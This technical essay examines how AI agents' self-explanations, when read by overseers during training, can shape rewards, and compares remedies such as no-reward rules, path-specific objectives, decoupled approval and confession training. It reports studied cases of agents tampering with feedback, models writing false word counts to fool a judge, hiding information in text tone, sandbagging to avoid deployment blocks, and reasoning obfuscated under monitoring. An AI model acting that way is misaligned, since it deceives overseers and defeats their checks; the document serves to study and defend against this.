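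Barker and Leonetti wanted this effect because they aimed to let people specify behaviour in words. But the procedure would be the same for a phrase that an overseer likes to read. The policy learns to reach latent states that the translator maps to that phrase. The policy reached the right objects because the translator's descriptions of them were accurate. If the translator had output "red key" for a red ball, a policy could have earned the same reward by going to the ball.

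The experiment doesn't test a head that was detached from the start. By default, Somniloquy's translation loss shapes the world model, so the latent states may have been unusually easy to translate. This doesn't weaken the evidence about the reward path, because only the policy changed once policy training began. But the setting was easy, with a fixed environment and a handful of objects, and each measurement used ten test episodes. In a warehouse, explanations would be less reliable and an overseer would react less consistently than a phrase search, so learning would probably be slower.

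### Testing for a path from action to reward

Designers can look for this problem before training by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, a graph without loops whose arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram marks the agent's decision and the *utility*, the quantity that its training maximises. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses these diagrams to determine which parts of the world an agent could gain by influencing.

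Their central concept is an *instrumental control incentive*. Take a variable $X$, such as the text of an explanation, and imagine that $X$ responds as if the agent had chosen some action $d$, while everything else responds to the action it really chose. There is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some such change would alter the expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[\,U \mid \text{observations}\,\big]$$

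Here $U$ is the total utility and $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would have had under action $d$. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier criterion that also picks out variables the system would benefit from changing but can't affect, such as the user's original opinions. The requirement that the path start at the decision excludes these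 variables.

For the robot, the path runs from the action to the latent state, then to the explanation, the overseer's deduction and the reward. If the overseer makes no deductions and nothing else connects the explanation to the reward, the path is broken and the robot can have no incentive to influence the explanation. The stop-gradient doesn't appear in the diagram because the arrows represent how values affect each other, and a stop-gradient leaves values unchanged.

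Explanations can influence the policy through its reward even when nobody intends to reward them. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe a question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers. If investors read its prediction that a company will go bankrupt, they may lose confidence and the company may fail, which makes the answer correct. Suppose a screen on the robot displays its explanations during training. Workers who read "turning into aisle four" step aside, and the robot delivers its crate sooner. The explanation has raised the task reward, so the policy could learn to favour plans whose descriptions make people move, whether or not the robot needs the space.

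The criterion assumes one decision, but a robot makes thousands. Everitt and colleagues (2021) note that designers can treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision. Designers can also analyse one action at a time by fixing the policy the agent follows afterwards, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The next section, on remedies, covers that paper's proposal for training agents to disregard particular paths.

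A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. The overseer might deduct so little that the deduction never changes which route is best. Designers also have to know all the arrows, and it is easy to miss one such as the workers' reaction to the screen.

The criterion also does not cover side effects. In the two-route example, the crushed cable cover affects neither the explanation nor the reward, so the policy has no incentive to crush it or to avoid crushing it. The robot still crushes it more and more often because route B leads to better explanations. An engineer who checked only for incentives would find the incentive to influence the explanation but could still overlook the damage.

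### When explanations stop or redirect training

An overseer can change an agent's return without changing any individual reward, for example by ending a training episode whenever an explanation sounds dangerous. Dreamer agents calculate the return by adding the current reward to the discounted value of what follows, after multiplying that future value by a continuation flag that is 1 while the episode goes on and 0 when it ends. Ending the episode therefore removes all the reward the agent would have earned later.

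In the two-route example, suppose the rest of the shift is worth 3, without discounting. If the manager stops one in five of the trips with a reported breakage, route A loses $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ on average. This equals the earlier deduction and gives the same gradient of −0.10. Dreamer agents also learn to predict from the latent state whether an episode will continue, so the policy can learn in imagined rollouts to avoid the manager's interruptions. If the rest of the shift were worth less than zero, perhaps because the robot faced likely penalties, being stopped would raise its return. The policy would then learn to seek states that the head describes as dangerous.

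The manager might instead take over the controls briefly and let the episode continue. The effect depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed what common algorithms eventually learn when a supervisor sometimes replaces the agent's action. Some ignore the replacements completely, while others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid those that reduce reward. An arrow in the diagram therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm will respond to it.

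Explanations can also affect the policy through retraining. Suppose the manager orders extra practice in every aisle where an explanation mentions a collision. The practice takes place after the trip, so there is no path from the explanation to the reward that training maximises for that trip, and hence no incentive to avoid retraining. The explanations still determine what the policy practises, so it improves in the aisles where the head reports collisions and stays the same where collisions go unreported. If the training objective counts rewards over many months, including those earned after retraining, there is a path from the explanation to the reward.

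Overseers can also filter the training data. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved a pretrained robot policy by running it inside a world model that generates video. A vision-language model classified each imagined rollout as a success or failure at the robot's task. Guo and colleagues discarded the failures and trained the policy to imitate the successes, together with successful episodes from the real robot. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and they attribute 11.6 points to the imagined rollouts.

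The policy update uses no policy gradient, and its only reward signal is whether an episode stays in the data. Guo and colleagues show that it still approximates reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the old policy. Other work on language models reaches similar conclusions. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats removing bad examples as reward-weighted imitation. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$ to prove that imitating the kept examples raises a lower bound on expected reward.

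The link to the score-function estimator is short. Let $k(\tau)$ be 1 if the overseer keeps episode $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Imitating the kept episodes means raising the average of $k(\tau) \log \pi_\psi(\tau)$ over episodes from the old policy. At the start of training, when the new policy still equals the old one, the slope of this average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\psi}\!\left[ k(\tau)\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\psi(\tau)}{\partial \psi} \right]$$

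which is the score-function estimator with a reward of 1 for being kept.

In VLAW the judge watches video, but an overseer could filter episodes by their explanations instead. Suppose the manager discards 60% of the trips whose explanation mentions a breakage, and the agent imitates the rest. Route A starts at 50% of trips and falls to $0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) \approx 29\%$ after one round, 14% after two and 6% after three. The agent shifts towards the unreported breakage just as before, although nobody assigned a reward or thought of the filter as one.

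The effect of filtering also depends on which part of the agent loses the data. Guo and colleagues train the policy only on successes, but they train the world model on failures too, because world models trained mostly on successful demonstrations become too optimistic. A standard Dreamer agent trains both parts on the same stored experience and doesn't imitate past episodes. If the manager deletes the trips with reported breakages from that store, the world model trains on fewer dented cartons and may stop predicting them. The policy could then become more likely to take route A, and the head would have fewer predicted breakages to report.

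### Explanations read only after training

None of these routes can change the policy unless the robot is trained further after people read its explanations. If people first read them when the robot is in service with fixed parameters, they can stop it, reroute it or take it out of use, but its policy will stay the same. The robot's actions can still affect how much work it completes through people's responses to its explanations. But the policy was trained without this effect and can no longer adapt to it.

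The same holds when explanations are used to choose between plans during operation, as they were for Wu and colleagues' robot. If engineers later trained the policy to imitate the chosen plans, the choice would become a filter like the manager's.

Explanations read after one round of training can influence the next round through operating records. Suppose the manager stops forty trips in March because of the robot's explanations, and the robot's log records each one as an episode that ended early. In April, engineers add the log to the training data to teach the robot a new layout. The world model learns which latent states tend to precede a stop, and the policy learns to avoid them. This can happen even if the engineers never saw an explanation and the log contains none.

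Reading explanations during training is less risky if the overseer doesn't act on individual trips. An engineer might notice several descriptions of tight gaps and add a penalty for passing within half a metre of a shelf, as measured by the robot's distance sensors. Each trip's reward then depends on the measured distance, so the robot can't avoid the penalty by reaching states that the head describes more favourably. The engineer's choice of rule still depends on what the head can report, so a head with no word for cable covers won't prompt a rule about them.

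## Ways to keep explanations out of the reward

The simplest way to keep explanations out of the reward is to require that, during training, nothing anyone reads in an explanation may change the robot's reward, its training data or when an episode ends. Three other designs let the overseer do more with an explanation, but each depends on further assumptions.

### Reading without rewarding

Engineers apply the rule by sending the explanations to a log that the reward program cannot open. The manager can read the log but cannot enter a deduction.

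In the two-route example, the policy then learns from the task rewards alone, 1.0 for route A and 0.8 for route B. It comes to favour route A and dents a carton on nearly every trip. The manager can read about each dent but can't use the explanations to correct the robot. The dents can lower the reward only if someone finds them another way, for instance by inspecting cartons at the loading bay. The inspector has to check every carton or a random sample, because checking only the cartons that the explanations mention would let the explanations affect the reward again.

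Emergencies need an exception, because a manager who reads in the robot's explanation that it is about to hit someone has to stop it. Ending the episode would normally remove the reward for the rest of the shift. Engineers can largely cancel this effect by leaving the continuation flag at 1 and using the critic's estimate in place of the lost reward. If the rest of the shift would have earned a reward of 3, the interrupted trip still gets credit for about 3. This correction is only as accurate as the critic's estimate, and the training data will not include the collision that the manager prevented.

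A stricter version of the rule also covers people who react to explanations without meaning to reward anything. Everitt and colleagues describe it for a question-answering system called a *counterfactual oracle*. A biased coin decides whether people read each answer. If they read it, the system's reward is 0 whatever the answer. If nobody reads it, the system later gets 1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong.

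In the warehouse, this would deal with the problem of the screen making workers step aside. The screen would be on for some trips, randomly chosen in advance, and the policy would learn nothing from them. On the other trips, the screen would be blank and the policy would train as usual. The engineers would lose the training data from trips with the screen on, and workers would get no warnings during the rest.

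Developers of language models have debated a similar rule for the reasoning a model writes before answering. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) discusses OpenAI's recommendation against strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, because training on what a monitoring method detects teaches the model to defeat that method.

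*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) is less strict. It accepts that a signal is much more useful for evaluation if developers keep it out of training, but argues for choosing which signals to use for which purpose. It quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who points out that all training puts pressure on some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that some goals, such as acting for the right reasons, may be easier to specify from a model's internal state. This objection is strongest when an explanation is the only evidence of a fault. For example, an inspector can find a dented carton, but only the latent state may show that the robot passed someone safely by luck, without noticing them.

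Developers can also break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error also affected two earlier models. According to Redwood Research, checking the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes would probably have revealed it. If 8% of episodes are faulty, such a check would miss the error only about once in 4,000 attempts. But an earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples, and checking 100 samples would catch it at most 1% of the time.

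Redwood Research also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes. For the robot, engineers could replace "I will hit the shelf" with "the aisle is clear" in thousands of recorded trips and check whether any rewards, data filter results or episode endings change.

### Scoring the policy as if the manager's belief had not changed

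Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer react but change how training scores the policy. Their method, the *path-specific objective*, divides the agent's surroundings into a robust part $S$ and a *delicate* part $Z$. A delicate state is *subtle*, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political views are an example, since it may be wrong for designers to rank them.

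The manager's belief about a trip is also delicate. The robot's choices affect it through the explanations, and the engineers can't write a reward for the correct belief without knowing what happened on the trip. If they knew that, they could base the reward on it directly.

Ordinary training scores an action by the total reward that follows when the belief responds to that action. A path-specific objective uses

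$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $a$ the action under consideration, $\pi$ the policy for later actions and $\bar a$ a default action. $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the manager's belief would have changed over time after the default action. The action $a$ still affects everything else as usual, such as how soon the crate arrives. But $Z_{\bar a}$ doesn't depend on $a$, so the policy can't raise its score by changing what the manager believes.

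Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to set the default course of the delicate state. The most principled is to simulate what would have happened to it under a trusted policy. If that is impossible, designers can forecast how it usually develops or hold it at its current value.

In the two-route example, the manager deducts 0.6 after coming to believe that the robot broke something. The table shows the scores under three default courses.

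| Default course of the belief | Route A | Route B | Gradient on A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breakage | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.05 |
| As after a trusted policy that takes each route half the time | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| As after route A | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.05 |

In the second row, half of the default trips lead to a reported breakage, so each route has an average deduction of 0.3. Whichever default the engineers choose, the deduction is the same for both routes, so the gradient is +0.05 instead of −0.10. The robot no longer moves to route B for its better explanations.

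The result here is the same as if the manager had ignored the explanations. The two designs differ when something other than the robot's current action changes the manager's belief. Suppose an inspection convinces the manager that the shelving along route A is weak, so the manager deducts 0.3 for using that route. If training holds the belief fixed at its current value, route A scores 0.7 and route B scores 0.8, so the robot takes route B. The robot can adapt to what the manager believes without gaining anything by changing it.

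Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. When the person's position is treated as delicate state, the agent takes the long path, but if the person is already in the river, it takes the short one.

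Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a content recommendation simulation that other researchers had built. It had 10 user types and 10 article types, and the recommender earned a reward of 1 for each click. Users became more active when they clicked, and more interested in whatever they were shown. The recommender could therefore earn more by making users' tastes predictable. The researchers treated users' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty, which a good service may reasonably try to build.

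Each run lasted 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst, and the path-specific objective changed the score used to rank them. Over 100 random seeds, all three ways of setting the default course slowed the drift in users' tastes, and the simulated policy slowed it slightly more than the others did. Recommendations remained about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

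Tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing people the same kind of article. The method removes the incentive to influence the delicate state, but recommendations can still affect it, so the method is safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues note that stability is hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

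The manager's belief may well be unstable. Suppose the robot drives fastest with its crate raised, but the raised crate blocks the camera, so the explanations stop mentioning people nearby. The robot learns to raise the crate because doing so saves time, even though it gains nothing from the manager's mistake.

The engineers also need an adequate causal model. They have to know every way an action can affect the belief and calculate the reward for a combination that never occurred, such as a trip along route B followed by the belief that route A would have produced. Experiments generally can't measure such combinations beyond a single step. A simulator can, because it can replay a trip with the same chance events and a different action, but it would need a realistic model of how the manager reads explanations and decides on deductions.

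Cutting off an agent's influence on someone's beliefs can also prevent it from being useful. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player that is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack. A weak player earns 1 for retreating and 2 for not being attacked, so it does best by defending as a bluff. When the opponent's decision was fixed at a default, bluffing gained nothing and the player learned to retreat when weak.

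In the second game, the player could earn a reward only by signalling to another player where to bet. With that influence removed, the player learned nothing. A robot meant to warn the manager about spills would have the same problem, because a warning helps only by changing what the manager believes. Sahbane and colleagues found the best honest policy in both games by checking each candidate policy for deception and rejecting those that failed, but their check has to go through every possible situation.

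### Asking about actions the robot did not take

In *decoupled approval*, an overseer judges individual actions, but the action judged is chosen separately from the one carried out. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, have the policy draw two actions independently in each state. The agent executes the first, $a$, and asks the overseer about the second, $k$. The overseer scores the long-term merits of $k$, so training doesn't need to add up later rewards. A high score makes $k$ more likely, and $a$ gets no credit.

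Suppose the executed action leads to a state $s'$ that shifts the overseer's score by $c_{s'}$, whatever the query. If the overseer's undisturbed score is $\delta(s,k)$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\psi(k \mid s)}{\partial \psi}\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\delta(s,k)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\psi(k \mid s)}{\partial \psi}\right] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \log \pi_\psi(k \mid s)}{\partial \psi}\right]$$

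The shift can be averaged separately from the slope because the policy draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so their slopes sum to zero. The shift therefore adds noise to individual updates but has no effect on average.

For example, suppose the manager knows about both breakages and would score route A at 0.4 and route B at 0.2. But the cheerful explanation after a trip along route B adds 0.5 to whatever score the manager gives next. If the manager scores the route the robot has just taken, route B gets 0.7 and the gradient on A's logit is −0.075. With decoupling and equal probabilities, the explanation adds an average of 0.25 to each route's score. The scores become 0.65 and 0.45, and the gradient is +0.05, as it would be without the cheerful explanation.

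The proof assumes the shift is the same for every query. That assumption fails if the manager judges a proposed route by reading the head's explanation of it. The explanation of route A would include the dented carton, but the explanation of route B would omit the cable cover, so the scores would be 0.4 and 0.8 and the gradient would again be −0.10. The omission affects route B's score whether or not the robot drives there. Decoupled approval can therefore protect the manager's judgement from explanations of completed trips, but not from explanations of the plans the manager is scoring. Uesato and colleagues discuss a related exception, *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves.

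They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback the agent receives, so the agent can falsify it by moving the blocks. The table shows results for the policy-gradient versions of the approval methods.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
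| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval of single actions accounted for most of the improvement, because it gave the agent no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The tampering detector did not help because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well human overseers would do.

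People may find the job hard, because they have to judge what an action would have led to without seeing the result. Later work at Google DeepMind found a problem with simulating the rest of the episode and using the outcome as the score. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. When a frozen model made the decision and its result served as the score for the rewriting, the model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of the text. It did not learn this when a judge scored only the rewritten text.

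*MONA* therefore recommends that approval depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. The agent may explain its action before the overseer decides, though the paper warns that this can make it easier for a single bad action to win approval. A manager who relied on the robot's explanations would approve the route with the crushed cable cover.

### Rewarding a report for honesty alone

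An overseer can also score an explanation for its honesty, provided the score doesn't affect the reward for the behaviour being explained. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) applies this to a language model. After answering a user, the model is asked to write a *confession* that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores only the confession. If the model cheated, admitting it raises the confession's reward without changing the answer's reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where people can turn themselves in and keep what they gained.

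For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a report $e$, a simple form of the training update would be

$$R_{\text{answer}}\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta} \;+\; R_{\text{report}}\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x, y)}{\partial \theta}$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the answer with both its own reward and the report's, because the report comes after the answer. The model could then learn to give answers that are easy to report on. In the confession design, the report's reward is used to train only the report.

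Confession training separates the rewards for answers and reports, but both terms of the update change the same parameters $\theta$, so training the reports can still change the answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that influence can also run the other way, since rewarding outputs alone can change a model's unrewarded reasoning. A stop-gradient protects parameters, and a detached head could combine it with separate rewards. The manager would reward the head for reporting the dented carton, the stop-gradient would keep that training from changing the robot's policy, and the robot would still earn its full 1.0 for the trip.

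OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over the tests, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess was 4.4%. If this is a share of all responses, the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher, and would be 8.8% for a model that misbehaved half the time.

In another experiment, the model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put a false word count after each sentence, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues explain that if a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more whenever the judge can confirm it more than half the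 time. Confirming an honest confession is usually easy because it points to the fault.

The same reasoning applies to the reviewers who check only occasionally. Under their scoring, a false "the aisle is clear" earns 4 points on average, while an honest account of a close pass earns 3. If they scored only honesty, the honest account would earn the full 5 points and score higher than the false one without any extra checking.

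Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, so the robot would continue to dent cartons. They can also be incomplete. In one test by Barak and colleagues, models had a reason to underperform on purpose, and their confessions appeared to get worse with training. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a threshold that would have blocked its deployment. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI found that when confessions failed, the model was usually confused or had not noticed its mistake. A detached head would similarly fail to report a crushed cable cover that the latent state doesn't record.

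### What the manager may do with an explanation

Suppose the manager reads "I will hit the shelf in aisle four" while the robot is still training. The four designs allow different responses.

| Design | The manager may | The manager may not |
|---|---|---|
| No-reward rule | Record it and act on it after training | Change the reward, the data or the length of the episode |
| Path-specific objective | Deduct reward as usual | Use the deduction to teach the robot to avoid that route |
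| Decoupled approval | Let it affect their general view of the robot | Rely on it when scoring the plan it describes |
| Separately rewarded report | Score its honesty and train the head on the score | Lower the reward for the trip |

None of these methods lets the manager correct the robot based on what it reports about a trip. The correction has to come from other evidence, which the engineers can also use to train the explanation head. Suppose an inspector checks a random one in ten trips, including the floor along the route. The robot loses 6 points if an inspected trip broke anything, an average of 0.6 per damaging trip, and the head is rewarded for matching what the inspector found. Routes A and B are then worth 0.4 and 0.2 on average, whatever the explanations mention, and a slower route that broke nothing would beat both if its task reward was above 0.4.

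## What the agent and the head still share

Keeping explanations out of the reward prevents them from shaping the agent, but the agent's training still affects the explanations. A detached head reads a latent state that other losses keep changing. Those losses can remove a fact that people want described, or change how it is stored. If the same weights produce both the actions and the explanations, as in a language model that describes itself, a stop-gradient on the latent state does little to separate the two.

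### Reward keeps what helps the agent act

Suppose an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The specifications change between production runs, and accepting a defective part ends the run. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* to ask what information a policy needs. The smallest latent state that allows perfect decisions has two values, one for "accept" and one for "reject".

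An explanation head could use this state to report the decision but not the reason for it. If a wrong shape, a wrong size and a wrong colour are equally common faults, even the best head would name the right one only a third of the time.

The critic needs different information. It predicts future reward, which depends on how many parts are left. The smallest state sufficient for that prediction doesn't show whether the current part is defective. An agent with only that state would do best to reject everything, because accepting one bad part would end the run.

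Garcin and colleagues looked for this specialisation in agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. They trained three related algorithms for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game. In one version of each agent, the policy and the critic shared the network that turns images into features. In the other, each had its own. The researchers then sampled 4,096 time steps from each trained agent and estimated the mutual information between its features and several other quantities:

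$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. It is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if $X$ settles a question with two equally likely answers. The table shows how each measure changed for the PPO algorithm when the policy and the critic had separate networks instead of a shared one.

| What the features help to identify | Policy's features | Critic's features |
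|---|---|---|
| The training level | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two sets of features come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

The policy's features became better for identifying actions and almost useless for linking one moment to the next. The critic's features changed in the opposite direction on both measures. The separate networks also outperformed a shared network, even one with four times as many parameters, so designers have a reason to keep the two separate.

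Discarding details can help a policy in levels it has never seen. For a policy trained on a set $L$ of levels, with features $Z$ and returns that span a range $D$, Garcin and colleagues prove that

$$\text{return on training levels} - \text{return on all levels} \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels. A 20% drop in the information about levels lowers this limit by about 11%. A warehouse robot could likewise drive better in a new building if its policy ignored the details of the old one, although people may want its explanations to mention those details.

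### Which latent state the head should read

These results suggest that an explanation head should read the world model's latent state, before any layers that belong only to the policy or the critic. This is an inference, since Garcin and colleagues studied agents without world models or explanation heads. A Dreamer agent's world model has to predict images, so its state should contain more of the scene than the policy's layers do. The head can receive the planned actions too, also through a stop-gradient, so that it doesn't have to infer them.

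This choice makes it easier to describe the scene but harder to say why the robot acted, since the state also contains facts that the policy never uses. Engineers could check whether the crate's colour could have mattered in the earlier example by training a second small network to read it from the policy's last hidden layer. All the information that determines the action passes through this layer, so if it contains nothing about colour, the explanation shouldn't give colour as a reason. If the second network can't read the colour, that doesn't prove the colour is absent, because the layer might encode it in a form the network can't decode.

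### Blocking the policy's gradient from shared features

Designers can also place a stop-gradient in front of the policy to keep its reward from shaping the latent state. Hassler and colleagues do this in FoAViS, the vision system that processes an image through a series of glimpses. Their paper derives the gradient that the stop-gradient removes.

Let $H$ be the features in the shared memory. The gaze policy turns them into one logit $z_k$ for each of 4,096 places it could look next, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities $\pi_k$. If the policy looks at place $f$ and earns a standardised reward $\tilde r$, its loss is $-\tilde r \log \pi_f$. The slope of the logarithm is

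$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_f}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k=f] - \pi_k$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=f]$ is 1 for the chosen place and 0 for every other. The chain rule then gives the gradient that reaches the memory:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial H} = -\tilde r\, J^{\top}(e_f - \pi)$$

Here $e_f$ is a vector with a 1 at the chosen position and zeros elsewhere, and $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the features. If the policy reads $\mathrm{sg}(H)$, the gradient is zero, but the policy still learns because its own parameters also affect the logits.

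A confident policy makes this gradient vary greatly between samples. Suppose there are three places with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. If the policy looks at the likely place, $e_f - \pi$ is $(0.02, -0.01, -0.01)$, which has length 0.02. If it looks at the second place, the vector is $(-0.98, 0.99, -0.01)$, with length 1.39, almost 60 times as long. In FoAViS without the stop-gradient, at most 1.4% of the samples accounted for between 34% and 55% of the total gradient. The largest slope in $J$ also grew about 170-fold on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, which made the rare large gradients even larger.

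The table shows performance with and without the stop-gradient. Scores for ImageNet and cluttered digits are the percentage of images identified correctly. Scores for ADE20K and COCO-Stuff measure how well the system outlines everything in a scene, from 0 to 100.

| Images | With stop-gradient | Without | Without, but with a much smaller policy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered digits | 99.3 | 98.8 | 95.1 |
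| ImageNet | 61.6 | 25.5 | 61.4 |
| ADE20K | 24.3 | 18.1 | 23.1 |
| COCO-Stuff | 24.9 | 17.9 | 24.1 |

The ImageNet system did worse mainly because its features were worse, not because it looked in the wrong places. The first glimpse is always at the centre of the image, yet accuracy after that glimpse alone was 21.4% without the stop-gradient and 52.1% with it. In the single run that tested it, reducing the weight of the policy loss to a tenth only delayed the decline. Hassler and colleagues haven't identified which property of the bursts causes the harm. The small policy head's choices stayed more varied, its gradient was steadier, and it recovered most of the lost performance on natural images, so a policy gradient may not always be harmful.

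Even with the stop-gradient, the policy influenced the features through the data it collected. A system trained with its own gaze policy reached 68.5% on ImageNet, while one trained on random glimpses reached 66.3% when given the same learned policy's choices. The features had apparently adapted to where the policy tends to look. Garcin and colleagues found a similar effect between fully separate networks. The critic affects which actions the policy learns to take, and this led the agent to collect images with more information about future reward.

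An explanation head therefore inherits the gaps in the agent's experience. If the warehouse robot's policy avoids aisle nine, its world model is trained on little data from there, and the head will probably describe that aisle badly.

### When the encoding changes after the head has learned it

A head can also become inaccurate when the latent state still contains the fact it describes. Suppose one number $s$ in the robot's latent state is $+1$ when a person is near and $-1$ when the aisle is empty. The policy sets the speed to $v = 1 - 0.5s$, so the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second near people and otherwise drives at 1.5. The head gives "person ahead" the probability

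$$\sigma(4s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4s}}$$

which is 98% when someone is near and 2% when the aisle is empty.

The robot then trains on a new layout, and the encoder now represents the same fact as $-s$. The policy adapts by using $v = 1 + 0.5s$. The robot drives exactly as before, but when someone is standing in front of it, a head fitted to the old encoding gives "person ahead" a probability of 2%. Its loss on that description rises from 0.02 to 4.0.

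| Person near the robot | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the latent state | +1 | −1 |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old head's probability of "person ahead" | 98% | 2% |
| Refitted head's probability | – | 98% |

Nothing rewarded the robot for hiding the person. Its losses depend on the information the networks can extract from the latent state, so they don't determine whether $+1$ or $-1$ stands for "person near". Most changes would be more gradual than a sign reversal. If the fact is stored along a direction in the latent state that rotates over time, the head's probability falls to 88% after 60 degrees and to 50% after 90.

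Language models drift in this way after ordinary updates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to detect things such as harmful requests and personal information in two models' activations, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Storing the weights at lower precision caused such a drop in at most about 3% of tests.

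In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the information had usually survived. Large drops occurred in 57% of tests for personal information but only 8% of tests for whether the model would refuse a request.

Drift can be faster during heavier training. Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the information was still recoverable. But drift isn't inevitable. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship worked almost equally well before and after post-training when they read activations at the text itself. At the last position before the answer, even probes fitted to the updated model did worse in four of six model families on at least one set of texts.

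### Refitting the head and keeping a record

The obvious remedy is to refit the head on new latent states and target descriptions. A head that learns alongside the agent does this continuously. There is also a cheaper method that needs no descriptions. Engineers run the same recordings through the old and new encoders, giving pairs of latent states $s_i$ and $s'_i$, and find the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ that minimise

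$$\sum_i \lVert A s'_i + b - s_i \rVert^2$$

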